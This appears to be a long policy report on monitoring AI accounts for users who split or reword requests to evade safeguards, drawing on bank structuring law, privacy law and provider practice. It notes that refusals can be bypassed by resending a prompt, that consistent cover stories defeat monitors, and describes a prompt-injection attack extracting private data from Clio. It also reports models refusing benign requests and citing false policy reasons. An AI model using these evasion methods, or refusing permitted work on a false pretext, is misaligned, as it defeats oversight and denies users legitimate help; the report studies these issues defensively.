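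Most successful structuring cases include evidence beyond the transactions themselves, according to the Second Circuit. For example, a man named Gibbons asked a bank for a single cheque for more than $52,000. When the bank told him about the reporting rule, he asked instead for six cheques, each for less than $10,000. In *United States v. Beidler*, another appeals court held that a defendant's extensive efforts to hide the splitting were enough to infer that he knew he was breaking the law. In *United States v. Simon* (1996), the Second Circuit applied the same strict test that had helped Ratzlaf and upheld the conviction of a stockbroker who had made 14 deposits totalling more than $130,000 in eight days.

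These cases suggest that a provider might look for effort that makes sense only as evasion, a change of approach after the user learns the rule, and concealment. An innocent explanation is more plausible if the user often does openly what they are suspected of hiding.

An AI user learns from a refusal that the model won't answer, much as Gibbons learned about the report from the bank's warning. Gibbons had no reason to think the bank was mistaken about the rule, but the AI user may have good reason to think the model misunderstood the question, so wanting an answer anyway is not proof of bad intent.

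### Mistaken refusals

Current models still refuse many harmless requests in tests designed to provoke such mistakes. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) used 7,664 prompts from public refusal benchmarks, of which 5,914 were labelled benign. The classifier that screens requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stopped 794 prompts before they reached the model, including 517 benign ones, almost 9% of the benign total. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline questions, so the rate there should be much lower.

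The models also differed in how much they refused. Opus 5 refused another 790 prompts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1,990. A user who takes a refused question to another model may simply have found one that classifies it more accurately.

Sometimes the model gives a false reason for refusing. In a programming chat described in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a user asked for help collecting data from a website. The model answered that this "is unethical and against the policies of OpenAI", but it actually couldn't help because it had no internet access. The user had no reason to respect a policy that the model had misapplied.

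Refusals are also partly random. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to study how people react to refusals. He searched public chat logs for pairs of conversations that began with nearly the same risky request, where the same model refused one user and answered the other. The largest datasets contained hundreds of such pairs, some with identical wording. A user can therefore get past a refusal by resending the same words.

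Kireyev compared how often the two groups of users sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, a refusal made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. He found no clear effect in the other six, although in one of them, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals may have made users more likely to continue. Kireyev attributes this to a group of users who kept retrying.

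So continuing after a refusal is fairly normal. But the study doesn't show how many users reworded the request, and it counts anyone who tries again in a new conversation as having left.

### How often people rephrase

Many people rephrase requests that the model has already answered. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied 275,635 story requests in WildChat, a collection of chats whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They grouped requests that shared much of their wording and worked out which earlier version each one came from. The result was 24,291 "edit trees", each showing how users had varied one original request.

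Much of this editing would look suspicious without context. A model labelled about 24,000 edits as changing the wording but not the story, and almost 9,000 as adding to the chatbot's assigned role or the format of its answer. Users trying to get round a refusal may make the same kinds of change.

Users also normally switched conversations when they edited an earlier request, doing so 94% of the time. Similar requests often came from different internet addresses. The researchers think most of these users had probably changed networks or used a VPN (a service that hides a user's address), although some may have copied a prompt from a forum. A monitor that compares requests across accounts could mistake these users for a coordinated group.

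Refusals are too rare to explain most rephrasing. They made up about 2.5% of responses in one large collection of chats and less than 1% in WildChat, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Users' feedback was mostly about poor answers, so a monitor that flagged people for rewording their requests would mainly flag those who were dissatisfied with an answer.

No comparable figures exist for splitting a task into steps, but doing so is standard advice for getting good results from a model. A programmer who asks for one function at a time can test each before moving to the next.

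### Signs of deliberate evasion

Honest users also do all these things, so a provider needs signs that are much more common among evaders. No study has measured how much more common any of these signs is, so the ratings below are judgements based on the court cases and chat logs.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The user resends a refused request almost unchanged. | Refusals are partly random. | Very weak |
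| The user splits a job into steps or opens a new conversation for each version. | Many people work this way. | Very weak |
| The user explains their purpose only after a refusal. | They didn't think they had to. | Weak |
| The user tries many wordings of one refused request. | The safeguard keeps making the same mistake. | Moderate, or strong after hundreds of attempts |
| The user spreads one job over several accounts for no practical reason. | They have separate accounts for work and home. | Moderate |
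| The user gives purposes that contradict each other. | Several people share the account. | Strong |
| The user invents an approval or other evidence. | They are testing the safeguards with permission. | Strong |
| The user says elsewhere that the answers are for something harmful. | They are joking or writing fiction. | Very strong |

A user who gives a new reason after a refusal may be clarifying an innocent request or trying to evade the safeguard. For example, a user who is refused after asking which medicines are dangerous together might explain that she is a nurse checking a patient's prescriptions. That gives the provider information it needed to judge the request. But if she is refused again and says the question is for a crime novel, and then for a chemistry lesson, she seems to be searching for an excuse that works.

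To tell evasion from ordinary rephrasing, a monitor mainly has to judge whether the new wording makes the request clearer or hides what the user wants. A language model could compare the versions and look for contradictions, but none of the monitors tested so far has been evaluated on that task. Zhang and colleagues propose a cruder method, which is to look for rapid changes in what the user seems to want, such as a switch from general questions to requests for sensitive data. They haven't tested it, and people often change the subject in a long conversation.

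Splitting a job across several accounts resembles MacPherson's visits to three banks, and is most suspicious when one account would have been cheaper and easier. But many AI services limit usage, and a user who opens a second account to get more free answers may be breaking the rules without hiding anything dangerous.

A provider should also look for evidence of innocence, comparable to Taylor's large deposits. If a user asks for separate parts of a task and later asks openly for the whole thing, they probably weren't trying to hide it. The open request has to come later, because someone who rewords refused requests will often have started with an open one.

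The strongest signs mostly catch careless evaders. An evader can avoid contradicting themselves by inventing one plausible purpose and sticking to it, like the hackers who told Claude they worked for security companies. Someone who splits a task well enough to avoid every refusal won't need to change their story. A provider that acted only on strong signs would flag fewer innocent users, but it would miss many of the evaders it most wanted to find.

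The provider also has to avoid treating its own mistakes as evidence against the user. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, all but one of the models used to monitor whole conversations rated the monitored model's refusal of a harmful request at 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion. If a monitor scored a mistaken refusal the same way, an innocent user would look more suspicious.

Even refusals are hard to count accurately. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, software that searched for typical refusal phrases found them in 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's responses, but only 20.9% of the responses were refusals, because the model often began with such a phrase and then answered. The software also missed many of Opus 5's refusals, which were more conversational.

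### Who would be flagged most?

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 10,000 of the million accounts belong to security professionals, and the monitor wrongly flags 30% of them and about 1.2% of everyone else. The overall false-positive rate is only 1.47%, but the professionals are about 25 times as likely as other users to be wrongly flagged.

Such a gap is plausible for security researchers, because their work is harder to tell apart from an attack than the ordinary coding and web tasks in Brown and colleagues' test. The attacks in that test were practice exercises from security competitions, in which people break into systems built for the purpose. Brown and colleagues treated these exercises as forbidden for the experiment, but said they weren't claiming that providers should refuse them. Flagging a student who was doing the same exercise for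 a course would count as a correct detection. A provider therefore can't learn much from the 1.47% about how often the monitor would wrongly flag people who work in security.

Monitors that react to early warning signs may be especially likely to flag these users wrongly, because someone who wants to protect a system and someone who wants to attack it may both start by finding out how it works. Pramod and colleagues' monitors often flagged mere preparation, and one of the 21 early flags the researchers examined was raised when nothing harmful had appeared.

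Biologists have a similar problem, since research on a disease can require the same knowledge as misuse of it. They also ask many sensitive questions, so they are wrongly blocked more often. Suppose a safeguard wrongly blocks 9% of borderline questions, as the Opus 5 classifier did with the benign test prompts, and users resend one in five of the questions it blocks. A virologist who asks 100 such questions would have about nine blocked and resend about two of them. Someone who asks only one would have about a 2% chance of being blocked and resending it. A rule that counted retries would therefore be far more likely to flag a virologist than someone who had once been curious about a virus.

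Something similar happened to cash businesses, which made up most of the cases involving lawful money in the 2017 audit of structuring seizures. A shop gets more attention because it handles a lot of cash, just as a virologist does because she asks a lot about viruses.

Fiction writers are also likely to be flagged wrongly, because they edit the same request repeatedly and often write about crime or sex. In the WildChat data, 43.5% of story requests were sexually explicit or otherwise crude, compared with 8.5% of all requests.

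There is less evidence about people writing in a second language. They may need several attempts to explain a request, and translation software can turn one question into several near-copies. A classifier trained mostly on English might also misclassify an unusual phrase. Deshmukh and colleagues excluded non-English conversations, and their logs don't record whether a user was a native speaker, so their results can't show whether non-native speakers rephrase more or whether monitors would flag them more often.

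A provider could measure some of these differences before using a monitor to restrict anyone. It could run the monitor silently on the accounts of vetted security testers and biologists and see how often it flags them. For other groups, reviewers could check a random sample of flags and compare error rates by language. Students and hobbyists would be harder to assess, because few have vetted accounts and their questions may look most like those of a beginner with bad intentions.

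## What does account monitoring cost users in privacy and access?

Account monitoring reduces every user's privacy, because a provider has to record what people ask before it knows which of them are evading its safeguards. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the provider would keep the histories of 999,900 innocent people to find some of the 100 evaders. Some innocent users also lose their accounts.

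### What a monitor has to keep

A stateless monitor can delete a request as soon as it has judged it. A stateful monitor needs at least some of these records:

| Record | What the monitor does with it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Text of requests and answers | Rereads them alongside a new request | Everything the user typed |
| Embeddings | Finds earlier requests with similar meanings | Often much of the text |
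| Suspicion scores | Adds them up over time | Who looked suspicious and when, but not why |
| Links between accounts | Combines several histories | That accounts the user kept apart belong to one person |

Software can sometimes turn embeddings back into text, even though people can't read them directly. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that exactly reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages, which are roughly two dozen words long. A database like TwinGate's could therefore reveal a name that a user typed, even though TwinGate stores no account information.

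Links between accounts can be sensitive even without any text. Someone might use one account at work and another to ask about their illness, and a provider that connects the two would know who is ill.

### How long providers keep conversations

The table shows how long the main providers keep conversations. The periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's API documentation, Google's *Gemini* and an older Google privacy notice (2025).

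| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to two years, safety scores up to seven |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI has security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm |
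| Gemini | 18 months by default, which the user can change | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them (2025 notice) |

Monitoring continues in private modes. OpenAI may keep a temporary ChatGPT conversation for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When a Gemini user turns off saved activity, Google (2026) still uses the chats to protect its users and the public, with some help from human reviewers.

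Anthropic keeps scores longer than conversations, which could put a wrongly flagged user at a disadvantage. After two years, the company may still have a record that a conversation looked dangerous, but not the conversation needed to check the score.

Banks and the government also keep financial records for longer than 30 days. US banks must keep most Bank Secrecy Act records for five years. In 2023, investigators could still open currency transaction reports (CTRs) from 2014, according to GAO's access figures.

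### Business customers

Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Zero data retention became harder to reconcile with stateful monitoring in 2026.

From June 9, Anthropic kept 30 days of conversations with its most capable models, even for these customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the aim as detecting attacks spread over many requests. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations, but approved reviewers could open flagged ones. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access.

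Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept this because they have their own confidentiality duties. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

OpenAI announced an alternative on August 19, while Anthropic still required retention, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic followed two weeks later with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which reached public testing in November. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that works roughly like this:

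1. The customer stores its requests and Claude's answers in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords.
3. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it sends an alert to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations.

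The alerts contain no prompts or answers, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer can look those up in its own storage.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also sends OpenAI the category and severity of each alert, which the company can use to decide whether to restrict the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that customers who disagree can share the relevant conversations in an appeal.

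Both designs suit a company that wants to catch a rogue employee or an intruder using the company's password. They are weaker if the company itself is evading the safeguards. Under Anthropic's system, the company would review the alerts about itself, while OpenAI would know that something was wrong but could not read the evidence. Software that analyses each customer's storage separately also can't group similar requests from different customers, which the clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues can do.

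Zero retention has exceptions as well. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report.

Individuals have no such choice. OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its most capable models. People who discuss their health or marriage with a chatbot therefore get less protection than a company that wants to keep its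 code secret.

### Bank records and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable government searches, which often means that police need a warrant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection doesn't cover a customer's bank records.

Federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey business had used subpoenas, which don't require the same proof as a warrant, to order two banks to hand over Mitch Miller's cheques, deposit slips and statements. By seven votes to two, the Court held that Miller had no legitimate expectation of privacy in the records. It reasoned that he had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and so had taken the risk that they would pass it on.

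Congress responded in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act. It gives customers notice of many federal requests for their records and a chance to object, but it doesn't stop banks from filing CTRs and suspicious activity reports (SARs).

The Court limited *Miller*'s reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, almost 13,000 points, without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. It stressed that the records revealed a great deal about his life and that a phone creates them automatically. It left the rule for bank records in place.

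AI conversations share features with both the bank records in Miller and the location records in Carpenter. The user chooses to type each message and knows that a company's computers will process it, as Miller knew that the bank would process his cheques. But the messages can be at least as revealing as Carpenter's movements. A conversation might include a user's symptoms, the fear that prompted them to visit a clinic and a draft of what to tell their family, whereas a bank statement might show only the payment to the clinic.

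In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of a customer's email. The email provider only carried messages between people, whereas an AI provider also produces the replies, so a court could treat it as the recipient of the conversation. But most users would probably expect a chat about their health to be at least as private as an email about it.

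### Chatbot logs in court

A log that a provider keeps for safety can end up being used for something else. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to erase (Gross, 2026, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*).

The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025. But in January 2026, another judge upheld a separate order that OpenAI give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, since someone who mentions an unusual job and a small town in the same message may still be identifiable.

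In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney–client privilege didn't cover documents that a fraud defendant, Bradley Heppner, had written with Claude's help while preparing his defence. His reasons included that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy said the company might disclose users' data. The ruling concerned privilege rather than warrants, but its reasoning resembles that in *Miller*.

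These cases strengthen the argument for deleting data early, because a court that orders a provider to stop deleting conversations can't recover those already erased.

### Is the monitoring justified?

Critics of the Bank Secrecy Act regard its reports as warrantless searches. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) argues that most reports help only after investigators have noticed a crime by other means. Investigators could ask a judge for a warrant at that point, so he sees no reason to collect reports on everyone else.

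Police, regulators and other authorised users searched FinCEN's database 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. Investigators may search for one suspect many times, so the number of people they looked into may be lower. Anthony says each search "should have required a warrant".

His estimate of 275 also counts only tax agency investigations that began with a report. His point about warrants is stronger, although investigators would first have to know which banks a suspect used, and they can learn that from the database.

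The Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). But two justices in the majority warned that extending the rules significantly would raise serious constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities and beliefs.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't normally apply when an AI company monitors its own service. But the ethical argument is similar to the one about anti-money-laundering monitoring, because the AI company also collects records on all its users to find the few who evade its safeguards.

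OpenAI wants conversations with AI to have privacy protections like those for talks with a doctor or lawyer, with an exception that lets automated systems monitor for serious misuse. Human reviewers may see the most critical cases, such as threats to someone's life or plans for a massive cyberattack.

This defence is partly persuasive. A successful attack could harm far more people than the monitoring inconveniences, and the provider may be the only organisation able to notice it. If software does nearly all the reading and deletes the text after a month, the intrusion on each user is small.

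But it also matters whether the monitoring works. Account histories have helped providers catch large copying and hacking campaigns, but they are much less likely to help catch someone who needs only ten ordinary-looking answers. A provider that cites the most serious dangers to justify storing everyone's conversations should therefore show that the stored data would help prevent those dangers.

### Limits under European law

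The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires private companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It sets no fixed retention period, so a provider has to justify the one it chooses, and keeping suspicion scores for seven years needs more justification than keeping text for 30 days. Stricter rules cover data on subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation, all of which people discuss with chatbots.

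The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. A monitor that scores accounts for signs of evasion fits this definition. Profiling is legal, but Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

A company may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and can contest the decision.

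Having an employee click "approve" may not be enough to avoid these rules. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in some of Uber's decisions to close the accounts of drivers its software suspected of fraud. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A suspicion score could fall under the same rule if reviewers almost always follow it.

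Article 22 might not help every banned AI user. Losing a chatbot used to plan holidays is probably not a significant effect, but a translator or programmer who earns a living with the account could lose something comparable to what the Uber drivers lost.

### Do people ask less when they know about monitoring?

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing what people looked up before and after June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, about the government's internet surveillance.

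*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. The articles had been gaining readers until then and lost readers afterwards. Reading an encyclopaedia article about a terrorist group is legal, so many of the missing readers had presumably done nothing wrong.

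In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker used Google search data on 282 terms in 11 countries and asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble. In the US, searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about two points on Google's 100-point scale, much less than the drop on Wikipedia.

Neither study followed individuals, so neither can show who stopped searching or whether those people found the information elsewhere. Public interest in terrorism may also have changed for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Both studies concern government surveillance, and a government can imprison people, while an AI company can usually do no more than close an account.

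The effect could still be larger for chatbots, because people type longer and more personal messages into them than into a search engine. A user worried about being flagged might ask about a medicine in general without saying that she has taken too many pills. The answer would be less useful to her, and the monitor would have less context for judging her next question.

### Losing an account

Banks that suspect a customer often close the account. Because SARs are confidential, American banks have trouble explaining the decision. The customer then can't correct a misunderstanding, such as the one about the bakery owner's deposits in the earlier example.

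British banks closed more than 340,000 accounts in the 2021–22 financial year, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator. Its figures don't show how many of these customers were innocent. For contracts made since April 28, 2026, British banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason. There are exceptions for suspected serious crime, so the customers most likely to need an explanation may still not get one.

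Online accounts can be just as hard to recover. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account. He lost his email, photographs and phone number. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account.

AI providers' classifiers make less dramatic mistakes. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged groups of conversations about job applications, computer networks and the combat statistics of characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A flag doesn't necessarily lead to a ban, and Anthropic generally didn't ban people for a single violation involving sexual content. But stateful monitoring adds up flags, so a keen player could accumulate many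 false ones.

OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to detect violations, and its penalties include account restrictions. A user who can appeal to a reviewer with access to the conversation has a reasonable chance of clearing up a mistake like the Dungeons & Dragons flags. An appeal is harder when the evidence is a link to another account, because the user may not know which account it is or what the two have in common. Explaining the link would help an innocent user respond, but it would also show evaders what to change.

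Even good statistics on appeals would be a poor measure of how many bans are mistaken. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, 500 users appeal and 50 get their accounts back. Then 10% of appeals succeeded, but only 0.5% of all bans were reversed. The 9,500 users who didn't appeal might be evaders who knew they would lose, or innocent people who moved to another service. To estimate the error rate, the provider would have to review a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

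### Clio and aggregate analysis

Providers can learn how people use their models without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic's system for this is Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in several stages:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
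4. A language model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another check removes any descriptions that still contain private information.

An analyst might then learn that many people ask for help with cover letters, but not who they are. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category. They also tested it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 50 million would cost around $24,000 at the same rate.

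No one tried to extract information in the privacy test. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and added fake conversations similar to the target's so that Clio grouped them together. The fake conversations included instructions that led Clio to reveal the target's illness.

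The attack revealed the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and almost every answer it gave was correct. It worked on fewer targets when the system analysed more conversations. The attacker also needs to see Clio's output, which is less of a barrier now that Anthropic has given some outside researchers access and published summaries. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that outside testers could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit didn't cover an attacker who adds conversations.

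When Anthropic uses Clio to find violators, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic used it this way to find networks of accounts that produced search-engine spam or sexual role-play, and accounts that resold access to Claude. In the spam case, no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

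Anthropic has to switch these protections off because they would hide the people it is looking for. If the minimum size were 50 conversations, someone who split a task across ten conversations would be filtered out in the third stage. Even without the minimum, Clio is built to find patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for rare behaviour such as a single case of extreme misuse.

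More rigorous privacy protection would not solve this problem. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a system's output hardly depends on any one person's data. Suppose an output names a user as suspicious. If the guarantee covers the user's whole history, the probability of that output can differ by at most a factor of e^ε between a version where the user is an evader and one where the same user is innocent. Here ε is a number that sets how strong the protection is, and smaller values protect more. It follows that

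recall ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor could catch at most about 0.27% of evaders. A system that reliably hides what each person did can't also reliably identify evaders. Differential privacy could still help a provider publish statistics about evasion, such as which subjects people most often split requests about.

### Keeping less

The simplest way to protect users' privacy is to delete conversations sooner, which also limits how much a hacker could steal or a court could demand. But it helps patient evaders. If someone sends one part of a task each week for 12 weeks, a monitor that keeps conversations for 30 days never has more than five parts at once. Keeping them for a year would capture all 12 parts, but would also mean storing a year of everyone else's conversations.

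A provider could instead keep only the suspicion scores. It could still notice that an account had made ten requests that each scored 0.4, but it couldn't compare a new request with earlier ones or check whether the ten belonged to one task. Without the text, reviewers would also have trouble clearing an innocent user. Keeping the text of flagged requests for a short time would let them check, but the provider would then be storing the conversations that people may most want to keep private.

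Another option is to store only requests on high-risk subjects, such as dangerous biology and cyberattacks. If 2% of conversations concerned these subjects, a provider with 50 million conversations would keep one million of them. Most people would then have no stored history. But the monitor would miss any part of a task that looked unrelated to these subjects, and a user who splits a task well produces such parts.

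The remaining loss of privacy would fall mainly on people who work in these fields. The service might store most of a virologist's questions, but it would store none from someone who uses it to write cover letters. The virologist could regain some privacy if her laboratory had an account with its own storage, but a student with the same interests probably couldn't.

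## Should AI providers report suspicious accounts to each other or to the authorities?

AI providers have good reasons to warn each other about large misuse campaigns and to tell the police about credible threats to people. The case for requiring them to report every user they suspect of evading safeguards is much weaker. A bank that suspects structuring must report it to the government, but an AI provider that suspects a user of splitting or rewording requests mostly decides for itself whether to tell anyone.

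### The law behind bank reports

A US bank generally has 30 days after detecting suspicious activity to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about the report, and an employee who deliberately does so risks up to five years in prison. This secrecy keeps launderers from moving their money before investigators arrive.

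If the customer finds out about the report anyway and sues, the bank has legal protection, known as a safe harbour. Without it, a bank might hesitate to report customers with the money to sue. Courts have disagreed about whether it covers reports made in bad faith. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has supported making the protection absolute, according to Morgan Lewis' *FinCEN Promotes Use of Section 314(b) Safe Harbor*.

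Together with the fines for not reporting, this protection encourages banks to file even when they have little evidence.

### Sharing between banks

SARs go to FinCEN, so one bank can't see what another has reported. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, lets banks share information directly. Participation is voluntary, though FinCEN strongly encourages it, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. To be protected from civil liability, a bank must register with FinCEN, check that the other bank has also registered, and keep what it learns secure. FinCEN emphasised this protection when it reissued its guidance in 2020.

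Suppose a bank notices that a customer deposits $9,000 in cash and immediately sends it to an account at another bank. It can ask the receiving bank about that account and learn that four other people did the same thing that week. The banks may exchange these facts and file a joint SAR, but neither may tell the other about a SAR it has already filed.

FinCEN widened the scheme in June 2026 by confirming that it covers fraud. America's Credit Unions, a trade group, had asked for the change and welcomed it in *"Fraud" and the 314(b) Safe Harbor*. According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*, a bank may also warn another bank about a prospective customer to help it decide whether to open an account. The protection sometimes extends to sharing with foreign institutions.

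But a bank still needs a suspicion before it knows whom to ask about. Five Dutch banks tried to solve this problem in 2020 by founding Transactie Monitoring Nederland. The company combined the banks' payment data on business customers, whose identities were coded, and looked for patterns that no single bank could see. The Dutch data protection authority warned that pooling everyone's transactions would amount to mass surveillance. In 2024 the EU adopted rules that allow such sharing only in narrower circumstances, and the banks began winding the company down. Because they did so for legal reasons, the closure is weak evidence about how well pooled monitoring works.

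Singapore chose a more limited design. Since April 2024, six large banks have been able to share information about a customer through a government platform called COSMIC, but only if the customer shows several warning signs.

### What AI providers tell the police

OpenAI's published rules concern violence. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation and trained staff then read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI investigates serious cases further and notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

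Trying to get round the safeguards breaks OpenAI's usage policies but doesn't meet this test by itself. If a user splits a dangerous question into parts but never threatens anyone, OpenAI might close the account without telling the police.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It didn't give a breakdown by country, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any of these numbers.

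A referral to the authorities can lead to an arrest. In one case, OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police in Brazil then arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty.

A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to a *USA Today* story summarised in IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The woman had saved many threatening messages from him, so the police could compare them with what he told ChatGPT. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

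In both cases, the investigators reportedly received the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. This may be enough when the user has made a threat. But a report about a split task would be far less useful without the replies, because the danger depends on what they provide when combined.

Anthropic publishes less about its referrals. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two cases within six weeks in which the company voluntarily went to the police. One concerned a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for such referrals.

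The police also ask providers for user data. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows disclosure in response to valid legal process, or without it in an emergency that threatens someone's life or could cause serious injury. The number of requests is rising quickly. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of conversations and ten emergency requests, and disclosed data in only one of those ten. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026.

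### A reporting duty that already exists

American providers already have to report child sexual abuse imagery when they find it. They send the reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and forwards them to law enforcement, according to OpenAI's child safety reporting. These reports far outnumber those about violence.

| What the provider finds | Who decides whether to report it | Who receives the report | Published numbers |
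|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | US law requires a report | NCMEC | 126,597 from OpenAI and 15,079 from Anthropic, January to June 2026 |
| Threats of violence | The provider | Police | Over 200 from OpenAI, July to September 2026 |
| Split or reworded requests | The provider | Police, other companies or nobody | No separate count |

The child safety system works on this scale partly because much of the material is easy to recognise. Hash matching produced about 84% of Anthropic's reports, according to the company's *Transparency Hub* (2026). The software compares a digital fingerprint, or hash, of an uploaded picture with the hashes of known abuse images. A match is strong evidence whatever the user's purpose was. Nobody could compile a similar list for fragmentation, because the same harmless-looking question can come from an evader or a student.

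### Warnings between AI companies

AI companies share some information about misuse. Anthropic, for example, warned others about the platform that gave scientists covert access to its models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

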